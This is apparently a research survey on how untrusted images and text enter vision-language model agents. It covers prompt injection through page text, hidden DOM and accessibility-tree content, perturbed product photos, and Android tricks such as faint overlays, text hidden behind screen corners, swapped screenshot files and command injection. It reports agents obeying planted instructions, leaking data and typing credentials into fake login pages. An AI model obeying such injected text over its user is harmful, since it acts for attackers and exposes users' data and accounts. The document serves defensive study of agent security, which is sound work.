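# Isolating the entry points through which untrusted images and text reach vision-language model agents

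## What is an entry point in a vision-language model pipeline?

An entry point in a vision-language model (VLM) pipeline is a place where content from outside the developer's control enters the input of one of the pipeline's models. A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers turn a VLM into an agent by running it in a loop with software that gives it a view of a web page or desktop and carries out the commands it produces, such as clicks, keystrokes and file uploads. The pipeline is the whole chain of models and software that makes up the agent. Such an agent can shop, answer email or fill in forms while its user does something else. In doing so, it takes in much that neither the user nor the developer created, such as product listings, incoming mail and strangers' photographs, and anyone who can supply this content can try to steer the agent.

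### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A VLM also needs a component that turns an image's pixels into vectors of the same length. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares called patches (16 by 16 pixels, for example) and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder then runs the vectors through layers of attention, an operation that updates each vector with information from the others, and outputs an ordered list of visual tokens.

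The number of tokens an image produces depends on the model. Google's Gemma 3 reduces an image to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token with the same width as the language model's vectors. Anthropic counts one visual token per 28 by 28 pixel block for its Claude models, so a 1,280 by 800 pixel screenshot comes to 46 × 29 = 1,334 tokens. A seller's 280 by 280 pixel product photo inside that screenshot would cover roughly a hundred of them.

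The visual tokens then join the words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the design of the Qwen 2.5 VL models, describes the patch vectors as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". Write the visual tokens as v₁, …, vₘ and the text tokens as e₁, …, eₙ. The model produces its output one token at a time, drawing the k-th token yₖ from the distribution

p(yₖ | v₁, …, vₘ, e₁, …, eₙ, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

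Everything to the right of the bar can influence the next token, and therefore the agent's next click. Some VLMs keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and feed them to the language model through extra attention layers. This changes little for security, since the image still affects the output.

The patches also do not stay separate. The encoder's attention layers mix information across the whole image, so the vectors for the browser's own buttons may already contain some information from the seller's photo when they reach the language model. In Gemma 3, the visual tokens of an image continue to attend to each other there. A developer who knows which pixels the seller supplied therefore cannot separate the seller's content as cleanly in the vectors the model computes.

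### Why the model cannot tell orders from data

Other software can separate instructions from data. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because they predict the next token from the tokens so far without distinguishing instructions from data.

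Model makers label the input with role tags, which mark each part as the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. They also train the model to give tool output less authority than the user's messages. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from those activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself.

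They then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags in place, and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so their style affected the scores more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.

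Those experiments used text. Screenshots add another difficulty because one tag covers the whole image, including both the browser's controls and anything a stranger has posted.

Researchers have looked for a stronger way to mark which tokens are instructions and which are data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models of its day and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two, even with instructions in the system prompt and data in the user prompt. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture by rotating the vectors of data tokens, so that a word enters the model differently in data than in an instruction. Even this design requires someone to identify the data tokens before the model runs. The surrounding software may be able to do this for a page of text, but it usually has no record of who wrote what in a flat image of a page.

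### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest reading glasses on a shopping site. This request, called the task, enters the model's input as text, along with the developer's instructions and a list of the tools the agent may use. The software then adds an observation, which consists of a screenshot and perhaps the page's extracted text. The model generates its decision, which ends in a command such as a click at certain coordinates. The software performs the click, captures the changed page and appends the new observation to the input, and the next turn begins. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this loop in which the model emits either a tool call or a message to the user on each turn, and the loop stops at a final message or at a cap on the number of turns.

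Anthropic's *Vision* guide notes that in agentic workflows each request resends the full conversation history. A hostile listing that the agent scrolled past on its third turn can therefore still be in the input on its tenth, unless the developer trims the history. The agent's actions also determine what it reads next, so one click on an attacker's link can bring in a whole page that the attacker chose.

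### Prompt injection, legible and otherwise

Prompt injection means planting content in an agent's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In direct injection the attacker types into the prompt, while in indirect injection the attacker has no access to the system and writes something it will later process. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

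The definitions of "direct" and "indirect" are not settled. Zhang and colleagues call a channel direct if the user supplies the document, even a forwarded email, and indirect if a tool fetches the content. Under this definition, the recruiter's CV would change from indirect to direct if the recruiter uploaded it by hand. Authorship is a more useful test for tracing entry points, because the recruiter did not write the CV in either case.

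An attacker who can place an image in front of the agent can write legible instructions in it. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases of this kind, with instructions in pop-ups on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in messages on replicas of chat and email services. A person looking at the screen would usually notice them, but in the benchmark's scenario the user has handed the task to the agent and is not watching.

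An adversarial perturbation contains no words. It is a small, computed change to an image's pixels that alters what a model makes of the image. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, gave their attacker the powers of an ordinary seller, who can edit one product photo and nothing else. If x is the original photo and x′ the altered one, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the attacker had to respect

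maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 16/256,

so that no value moved by more than about 6% of its range. The photo filled around 5% of the page. Against agents built on the models of 2024, such changes achieved the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases.

The two attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. Wu and colleagues computed their perturbations using models whose internal parameters they knew, while an attacker using a legible instruction needs only a place to write it. Defenders can use text-recognition software to extract a legible instruction and pass it to a filter, but the software finds no instruction in a perturbed photo of a pair of shoes.

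### What an attack success rate measures

The 67% above is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. The definition of success varies considerably between studies.

| Test | What counts as success | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The run's outcome meets the attacker's goal | A hand-written check for each task |
| Cao and colleagues, attempted rate | The agent tries to carry out the malicious task | Majority vote of three language models |
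| Cao and colleagues, success rate | The agent completes the malicious task | Majority vote of three language models |
| Zhang and colleagues, DirectInject | Any executable call to the attacker's chosen tool, whatever the arguments | The benchmark's parser |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDojo (strict) | The exact goal, with the required arguments, for at least one of seven attack templates | The benchmark's security check |

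Whether a study counts attempted or completed attacks can affect the reported success rate more than which agent it tests. On the replica BBC pages, Cao and colleagues found that a browser agent running GPT-4o attempted the malicious task in 94.7% of cases and completed it in 49.1%. Either figure could be reported as the attack's success rate. The gap can be smaller, for example when Zhang and colleagues also counted failed attempts on AgentDojo, a suite of tasks for tool-using agents, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rose from 90.0% to 95.4%.

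Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong agent could already complete, and started each run on the page with the planted content. Their rate therefore covers only agents that have already encountered the attack, and doesn't measure how often an agent would encounter it in ordinary use.

The number of tries also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one method had 392 chances per goal and the other had one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98 of working at least once in 392. The paper's examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce forbidden material, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on vision-language model agents.

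Errors by the judge distort the figure further. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In one worked example, two systems with a true rate of 50% come out at 60% and 46%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both. A 60% in one paper and a 20% in another therefore say little about which agent is safer. Comparisons inside a single study, with the goals, tries and scoring rule held fixed, stand on firmer ground, provided the judge errs about equally often on each system.

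### Channels and trust

A channel is the route and form in which content travels from its source to a model, such as page text, screenshot pixels, or a tool result. The seller's description of the glasses may reach the agent both as text taken from the page's code and as pixels in the screenshot. A developer who cleans up only the text leaves the screenshot channel open.

Each model in an agent also has its own input, and therefore its own entry points. Some of the agents that Wu and colleagues attacked had a captioner, which turns an image into text before the deciding model reads it, and some had an evaluator, which checks whether the agent has finished the task. The researchers hijacked agents by attacking only the captioner or only the evaluator. A full inventory of a working agent's entry points therefore includes the inputs to these models as well as screenshots and page text.

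Wu and colleagues divide the agent's environment into trusted and untrusted parts, and let the attacker modify only the untrusted part. On the shopping site, the seller's photo and description are untrusted, while the platform's layout is trusted. More generally, content is untrusted if someone other than the user or the system's operator may have written or altered it. Most product descriptions are harmless, but they still count as untrusted because the seller can write whatever they like in them. The software often cannot tell which results an attacker could have touched, so Zhang and colleagues treat every tool output as untrusted.

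### Training, detection and isolation

Developers can train the model to resist injected instructions, and some current models resist them well. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.8% for GPT-5.5 with no added defence against fixed attack templates on AgentDojo. On the suite's banking tasks, the ASR was 19.0% against a pool of attacks that automated tools and paid experts had refined by trial and error. The two tests differ in tasks and number of attacks, so the increase does not measure the attackers' skill alone, but it shows that the low ASR in the first test does not guarantee resistance in other conditions.

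Detection puts a filter in front of the model to find and remove bad content. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction, and attackers have also adapted to get past more sophisticated detectors.

Isolation restricts where untrusted content can go and what it can affect. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they don't rely on the model's judgement. David C favours such safeguards and repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more privileges than whoever supplied the material it processes. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only tools that its owner would let a stranger use. Other designs keep untrusted content away from the planner, the model that decides which actions to take, or hide parts of the page from it.

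Isolation is difficult because an agent may need untrusted content to do its task. In the errand above, the agent cannot find the cheapest reading glasses without using prices that the sellers wrote.

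## Which entry points does an agent have, and who can write to each?

The shopping agent needs the sellers' content, so its developer needs to know who can write to each entry point. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) counts part of a web page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays, even without writing the content themselves. The time beside a forum post is user-generated because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" that the site prints in front of it is not.

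For the agent's other inputs, the earlier definition of untrusted content serves as the test.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What access an outsider needs | Would the user see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The developer, and whoever maintains any guides that the software copies in | Write access to the developer's systems or to the guides | No |
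| User request | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Text that the user copies, or a flaw in the software that relays messages | Pasted text, usually; text sent through a flaw, not necessarily |
| Uploaded document | Its author and anyone who edited it | A way to send the user a file or publish one for download | Only in the visible parts |
| Page text and DOM | The site's operator, sellers, reviewers, advertisers and outside scripts | An account on the site, a paid advertisement or a script that the site loads | Not in comments, metadata or hidden fields |
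| Accessibility tree | Whoever writes the page or app, and people whose content it displays | The same as for page text; on a phone, an installed app also works | Not in hidden elements or labels |
| Screenshot | Everyone whose content is on the screen | An account on the site, or an app that can draw over other apps | Usually, but not very faint text |
| Single picture on a page | The person who uploaded it | An ordinary seller's or poster's account | The picture, yes; a small perturbation, no |
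| Captions and recognised text | The software that reads the picture, under the influence of whoever made it | Control of the picture | No, because this text passes between programs |
| Tool results | The author of the email, page or record that the tool returns | A way to send an email, publish a page or edit a shared file | Only if the agent displays the result |
| Stored history | The agent, which copies from all the other entry points, and anyone who can edit the stored files | Content that the agent read earlier, or write access to the store | Rarely |

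### Requests, files and memory

Even the user's request has been open to outsiders. The security firm Koi discovered that Anthropic's Chrome extension trusted messages from a web address where an outdated CAPTCHA component let other websites run their own code. According to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, that code could pass instructions to Claude as though the user had typed them. A filter on page content would have missed these instructions because they arrived through messages between parts of the browser.

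The software needs a record of where each file came from. Seip and colleagues keep this record during each task, treating files the user created as trusted and files from the internet as untrusted. The user cannot tell whether a file is trustworthy by opening it. Anthropic warns in its help pages that an innocent-looking to-do list or email might contain invisible text with instructions for the agent.

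Stored history is harder because the agent itself moves text from one place to another. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The reviewer's words are then in the owner's form, and the next screenshot shows them there. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) records the text that its agent inserts and hides it in later observations. Without such a record, the software would have no basis for treating that field differently from the rest of the form.

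### Whether to trust the site's operator

Site operators wrote most of the injections that researchers have counted on the live web, yet several recent designs for web agents trust the operator and guard against the people who post on the site. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from the Common Crawl archive for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million URLs. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, people who supplied content such as job postings or marketplace listings wrote 17.6%, and commenters wrote 1.8%. The search covered only known phrases in text, so it would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording and any inside images.

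Many of these operators seem to want to disrupt or detect automated visitors. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, which would corrupt a crawler's output without stealing anything from a shopper. Still, an agent that follows links to unfamiliar sites cannot rely on the operator being honest. Seip and colleagues have the user list trusted domains in advance, which limits the agent to those sites.

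### Text that the user cannot see

An agent can receive the same web page in three forms. The DOM is the browser's structured description of the page, which it uses to draw what the user sees. The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen elements and their labels. The screenshot is an image of the rendered page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that screenshots serve people, the DOM serves scripts, and the accessibility tree serves assistive technology such as screen readers, and that none of the three was designed for agents.

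A browser applies rules about colour, size, position and visibility when it draws a page. Software that extracts text from the page's underlying structure may ignore those rules, so the model receives text that the user never sees. Anthropic gives the example of an email with instructions in white text. About 70% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection were in places that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Whether these injections reach a model depends on what the agent's software passes on. An HTML comment might reach an agent that reads the raw page, but not one that works only from screenshots.

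The DOM and accessibility tree can also include content that isn't on screen yet. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), an agent that reads them may consider a button further down the page before a screenshot-based agent has scrolled to it. A hostile comment at the bottom of a long page could reach the model in the same way.

Comparing a page's different forms would expose some hidden text, but the forms also differ on benign pages. Seip and colleagues note that a page's markup can remove visible elements from the accessibility tree or move them to a different branch. Iqbal describes a hidden form field that is missing from the tree although the browser submits it with the form. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Images have a similar problem, since resizing can change what appears in the version the model receives.

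Untrusted text can also appear in the browser's interface around the page. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic lists URL text and tab titles among the injection routes it tested. Seip and colleagues treat the URL bar as trusted, which they can do because their agent starts on a page the user chose and may click only on trusted addresses. If an agent can follow any link, the person who wrote the link also chooses what appears in the URL bar.

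### A shopping agent on a marketplace page

Suppose the agent works in a browser where the user is logged in to a marketplace. On each turn it receives a screenshot, the page's text and the accessibility tree, and it can click, type and scroll. It opens the product page for a pair of reading glasses. The page contains the marketplace's menus and buttons, the seller's picture and description, customer reviews and an advertisement.

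*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) sorts page content into four classes by origin: the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. The page for the glasses contains all four. Google lists user reviews and embedded third-party content among the places where injections against browser agents can appear.

A dishonest seller can alter the name, picture, description, specifications and price of their own product, but not the marketplace's menus and buttons, other sellers' listings, the user's request or the developer's instructions. The seller cannot edit a customer's review either, but can open a customer account and post one, and can also buy an advertisement.

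The seller's text also appears outside the product page. Choudhary and colleagues wrote rules to mark the untrusted parts of a test shop, and the rules had to cover product information repeated in carts, orders and confirmation messages. The name a seller gives the glasses therefore also appears at checkout. The shop owner's side of the same software needed 123 rule entries, against 24 for the customer's side. The owner sees the names and addresses customers enter, as well as their search terms, so a stranger may be able to put text in front of the owner's agent just by using the search box.

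Studies differ on whether to trust product listings. Villa and Tan treat the listings in their example shop as the developer's content, which is reasonable if the shop sells its own goods. Choudhary and colleagues mark product names, pictures and descriptions as untrusted, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) does the same for descriptions and reviews. On a marketplace, agents should treat listings as untrusted because the sellers write them.

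Seip and colleagues let their planner see text that fits a fixed pattern, such as a price or a date, because it cannot contain an instruction. A seller could still mislead the agent without an injection by entering a price that is too low and adding the difference to the shipping charge.

The advertisement is the hardest part to locate because advertisers often supply a script, which can write directly into the marketplace's own page. The browser then attributes the new content to the marketplace. Iqbal recorded one case in which an advertiser's script created a "Buy Now" button inside a site's own document.

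To find out how common this is, Iqbal loaded the front pages of 1,270 popular websites in September 2026 and traced which script had created or changed each element. The browser's own attribution missed 58.7% of the third-party elements. On shopping sites, it attributed an average of 8.3% of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 22.3% when Iqbal traced the scripts. Iqbal identifies parties by domain name, so these figures include services that the site hired as well as advertisers. They show how many parties could write to a page but don't measure how many are hostile.

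It also matters whether strangers control things the agent can click. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages and found that only 1.2% contained anything to click or fill in. Iqbal, however, found that 27.6% of pages had a third-party element that could submit a form and that the browser attributed to the site. The methods probably explain part of the difference. Villa and Tan used language models to judge authorship from the page's markup, which can miss a button that an outside script has made to look like the site's own.

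### Third-party Android agents

On a phone, the other apps are possible attackers too. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied agents that run on a PC and control an Android phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a connection meant for app developers. They describe a seven-step workflow:

1. The user types a task on the PC.
2. The agent asks the phone for a screenshot through ADB.
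3. The phone captures the screen and sends the picture to the PC, often by way of a file in shared storage.
4. The agent draws numbered boxes around the buttons and sends the picture to a VLM, along with the task and the earlier actions.
5. The VLM chooses an action, such as tapping element 3.
6. The agent turns this choice into a command for the phone.
7. The phone carries out the command, and the cycle returns to step 2.

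The attacker in this study has persuaded the user to install a malicious app but has no special control over the phone, the agent or the VLM. The study covers two attack surfaces. The first, screen perception, includes everything a screenshot captures, even things people cannot see. The second, misused channels, consists of the connections between phone and PC. The agents borrow these from debugging and accessibility tools because Android has no dedicated interface for agents.

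The researchers tried seven attacks on five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five were open to at least six.

| Attack | Surface | Permission the malicious app needs | Frameworks that resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very faint text over the screen | Screen perception | Drawing over other apps | None |
| Text behind rounded corners or the camera cut-out | Screen perception | Drawing over other apps | None |
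| Fake login page | Screen perception | Accessibility service | None |
| Altered screenshot file | Misused channel | Shared storage | MobA |
| Interception of text that the agent broadcasts | Misused channel | None | AppAgent, AppAgentX |
| Reading typed text through accessibility events | Misused channel | Accessibility service | None |
| Running a command on the PC | Misused channel | Depends on how the attacker plants the text | Open-AutoGLM |

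Success meant different things for different attacks. The faint text, the corner text and the altered screenshot succeeded if the model read the planted words or recognised a planted icon, whether or not it obeyed them. Six VLMs each read a harmless test sentence at 2% opacity in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The researchers place the limit of human vision at about 5% opacity, citing earlier work, and report no test of their own with users. These trials show that the entry point exists. The fake login page caused actual harm, because the agent typed the user's credentials into it in all 20 trials per framework.

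The corner attack relies on the shape of the phone. A screenshot is a full rectangle, but the display has rounded corners. In a corner of radius R, a row of pixels at distance y from the top edge has a hidden stretch of width

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²).

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels, so just under 80 pixels are hidden at y = 12. A few short words fit there. The user cannot see them on the phone, but the model receives them in the screenshot.

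Four of the frameworks save each screenshot under a predictable name in shared storage and retrieve it 50 to 500 milliseconds later. In that gap, a malicious app can alter the file, so the model receives an image of a screen that never existed while the phone's display looks normal. The attack worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on each of these frameworks. MobA streams the screenshot directly to the PC, so there is no file to alter.

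The two eavesdropping attacks copy what the agent types and give the model no input, so they exploit the agent's output rather than its entry points. Open-AutoGLM sends all the text it types as a broadcast, a system message that any app can register to receive. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA do this only for characters that their usual input method cannot handle, and the researchers chose a test with a non-English name to trigger it. AppAgent and AppAgentX never use broadcasts for typing.

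Open-AutoGLM encodes text before broadcasting it, which prevents the PC from running part of it as a command, but any app that receives the broadcast can decode the text. The other four frameworks pass the model's text unprotected to the PC's command line. In a demonstration against AppAgent, the user asked the agent to send Alice a message, and a malicious app with overlay and storage permissions was able to run a command on the user's PC.

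Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose countermeasures for most of the attacks but do not test them:

- **Screen attacks.** Increasing a screenshot's contrast may expose or wash out faint text. To catch a fake login page, the agent can check which app is in front before and after each action. The researchers see no complete software fix for the corners, although the agent can black them out.
- **Screenshot files and broadcasts.** The agent can stream screenshots directly and restrict its broadcasts to apps signed by the same developer.
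- **Commands on the PC.** The agent can pass text as a separate argument instead of pasting it into a command, which the researchers say prevents this attack entirely.

Direct streaming protected MobA and direct typing protected two other frameworks from interception, which is some evidence for these fixes. The proposal for accessibility events is less convincing. The researchers recommend clearing temporary files and controlling access to shared memory, but neither would stop an accessibility service from receiving the text as the agent types it. They also warn that asking the user to confirm risky actions will fail if the model decides which actions are risky based on a screen that the attacker has altered.

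### The Android accessibility tree

Other Android agents read mainly the accessibility tree. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in nine places and measured how often two such frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, followed them. In eight places, the instruction told the agent to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. Each framework ran with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B.

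MobileRun has four configurations, with or without screenshots and with or without a separate planning step. Eight attacks ran in all four. The ninth ran only in the two with planning, because it altered a stored guide that the other two don't use. With five trials of each combination, this gave (8 × 4 + 1 × 2) × 2 × 5 = 340 trials. Mobile-Use has no such guide and ran in one configuration, which added 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 trials. An attack succeeded only if the agent found the requested information and disclosed it.

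| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden element in a test app | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event description | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
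| Grocery list in a notes app | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Notes field of a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Stored guide to an app | 100% | 100% | n/a | n/a |

The overall attack success rates for MobileRun were 82.2% with Gemma and 54.4% with Qwen, compared with 75.0% and 15.0% for Mobile-Use. MobileRun's averages are raised by the stored guide, an attack that Mobile-Use did not face. On the eight attacks that both frameworks faced, MobileRun's rates were 80% and 49%, so the frameworks were close with Gemma but far apart with Qwen. Each Mobile-Use figure in the table is based on five trials, so a zero could easily hide a real weakness.

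In the hidden element attack, the app displayed ordinary text to the user and exposed the instruction only in its accessibility tree. Also giving MobileRun a screenshot, in which the instruction did not appear, made little difference. With screenshots, Gemma followed the instruction in all ten trials and Qwen in six of ten. Across all the attacks, screenshots lowered the success rate in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the other. The models evidently did not treat an instruction's absence from the screenshot as a reason to ignore it.

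Counting only completed attacks can understate the problem. With Qwen, Mobile-Use disclosed the build number in 40% of the hidden-element trials, but took at least one unauthorised step towards doing so in 80%. Such a step could harm the user even if the attack went no further, for example if it were a payment.

The attack through the altered guide succeeded in all 20 trials. MobileRun gives its planner these guides as advice on how to operate particular apps, so the text reached the agent as part of its own knowledge and did not have to appear on the screen. The researchers edited the guide themselves, but a real attacker would first need write access to it.

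The same caution applies to the rest of the table, because the researchers placed every instruction by hand. Anyone can publish a web page, and many calendars accept invitations from strangers, but writing to a private grocery list or a contact's notes field would usually require access to the user's account or a shared copy. Attacks through the web page need no such access and succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, so they are a more pressing concern than attacks through the grocery list, even though the latter succeeded more often against MobileRun with Qwen. The study did not include the leading commercial models, so these rates may not apply to them.

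## How can the risk from each entry point be measured?

A list of entry points shows who can write to an agent, but not how useful each one is to an attacker. A single attack success rate (ASR) for the whole agent doesn't show this either, because the same text can fail at one entry point and work at another.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on the AgentDojo tasks. They gave each agent a tool that the attacker controlled and put the same injection either in the tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the injection was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of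 models, the safer model in one test was the less safe one in the other.

For most of the 13 models, testing only tool outputs would not have missed a large weakness. It understated the higher of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points because the understatement was much larger for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and nobody could have identified those two models without testing both places.

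Other studies also suggest that risk depends on the entry point. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in group chats worked on every model tested, while those in emails succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), which covers chains of agents, reports that success varied about four times as much with the type of attack as with the model. Those attacks differed in content as well as in where they entered, so Sakib and colleagues' test with identical text is better evidence that the entry point itself matters.

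### The agent as a graph

The Agent Robustness Evaluation framework, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides an agent's overall risk among the connections between its parts. It represents the agent as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows called edges. One node stands for the environment, which supplies everything the agent observes, and another for the end of the task. The other nodes are the agent's components, such as a captioner or the planner (which the paper calls the "policy model"). An edge runs from one component to another that uses its output.

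In the simplest agent, one edge runs from the environment to the planner and another from the planner to the end. Adding a captioner creates a second path from the environment to the planner, through the captioner. A seller's altered photo can then reach the planner both as pixels and as a caption.

Wu and colleagues assign each output c that travels along an edge an adversarial influence, AdvIn(c). This is the highest ASR that could follow from c, whatever components come next, provided the attacker does not also attack those components. In a deterministic test environment, AdvIn(c) is either 0 or 1.

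| Output on the edge | AdvIn(c) is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Observation | It comes from the untrusted part of the environment |
| Caption | A planner that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal |
| Feedback to the planner from a checking component | A planner that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal |
| Action | It leads to the attacker's goal |
| Nothing, because the agent did not use this edge | Never (it is always 0) |

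The weight of an edge e is the average of these numbers:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from pₑ.

Here pₑ is the distribution of outputs on the edge after all the earlier components have run, including any the attacker has compromised. Since each AdvIn(c) is 0 or 1, λ(e) is the share of runs in which the edge carries an output that could lead the agent to the attacker's goal.

### A worked example

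Suppose an attacker has altered a picture, and in 80 of 100 runs the resulting caption contains an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal. The planner follows the instruction in half of those 80 runs, so 40 of the 100 runs produce an action that serves the attacker. The edge from the captioner to the planner then has a weight of 0.8, and the edge leaving the planner has a weight of 0.4.

The first weight is 0.8, even though this planner ignored half of the bad captions, because another planner might follow them all. It is therefore an upper bound on the ASR through captions for any planner the developer might install. The second weight is an upper bound on that ASR with this planner, whatever the developer adds after it. A filter on actions might stop some of the 40 harmful ones, and if the attacker cannot reach the filter, adding it will not turn any of the other 60 runs into successful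 attacks.

Comparing the two weights also shows that the planner halved the risk, since a component that passed on every bad caption would have left the weight at 0.8.

A weight depends only on what happens upstream of the edge, so a developer can reuse it when later components change. If the developer replaces the planner, the 0.8 still applies and only the 0.4 needs new tests. Replacing the captioner means measuring both again. This is more complicated in agents that run in a loop, because the planner's action on one turn helps decide what the captioner sees on the next. A new planner might open different pages, leading the same captioner to produce different captions on later turns.

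Some edges carry nothing in many runs. For example, an agent may make a second attempt only when a checking component rejects the first. If that component accepts 40% of first attempts, no edge in the second attempt can have a weight above 0.6.

Each ceiling also applies only to content that passes through its own edge. If a developer adds a component that reads the seller's listing directly, the attacker gains a new edge from the environment with a weight of 1, and the agent's total ASR can rise above the weight measured elsewhere.

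### Four routes to the same planner

Wu and colleagues applied the framework to VisualWebArena, a test environment with working replicas of a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. They wrote 200 tasks, each with its own goal for the attacker. The attacker tries either to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its price or colour, or to make it do something the user had not requested, such as adding an item to the cart.

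The attacker could either add one piece of text to their own listing or slightly alter one picture, within the limits described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the planner in each of the following tests.

| Route to the planner | What the attacker changed | Weight of the edge into the planner | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text | One piece of text | 1 (by definition) | 40% |
| Captions from an open-weight captioner | One picture | 0.92 | 31% |
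| Captions that GPT-4o wrote itself | One picture | 0.38 | 19% |
| Screenshot only | One picture | 1 (by definition) | 10% |

These results are from 2024, and developers have since moved to newer models. The comparison between routes is still useful because the planner and the tasks were the same for each route.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight captioner, so an attacker can calculate which pixel changes will produce a chosen caption. The attack put the attacker's text into 92% of captions, which gave someone who could only upload a picture nearly as much power as someone who could write on the page. GPT-4o, the planner, then acted on about a third of those captions (0.31 / 0.92 ≈ 0.34), so it provided nearly all of the protection on this route.

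When GPT-4o wrote the captions, the attacker had no access to its parameters and had to compute the changes to the picture on other models. The changes carried over to GPT-4o in 38% of captions. The attack success rate was half that, and some of those successes may have come through the screenshot rather than the caption, since the screenshot also contained the altered picture.

Without captions, the same kind of attack also had to keep working when the picture was a small part of a large screenshot instead of being viewed on its own. Wu and colleagues tested this separately, with four pictures on a blank background. When the page also had text describing the original picture, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with the smallest picture relative to the screen and 38% with the largest. Without that text, the rates were 29% and 55%. An accurate product description therefore gives some protection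 against an altered photo, but a dishonest seller who alters the photo also writes the description.

For this agent, removing the open-weight captioner would have cut the attack success rate through images from 31% to 10%. But it would also have removed the help with ordinary tasks that leads developers to add captioners.

### Evaluators can help or harm

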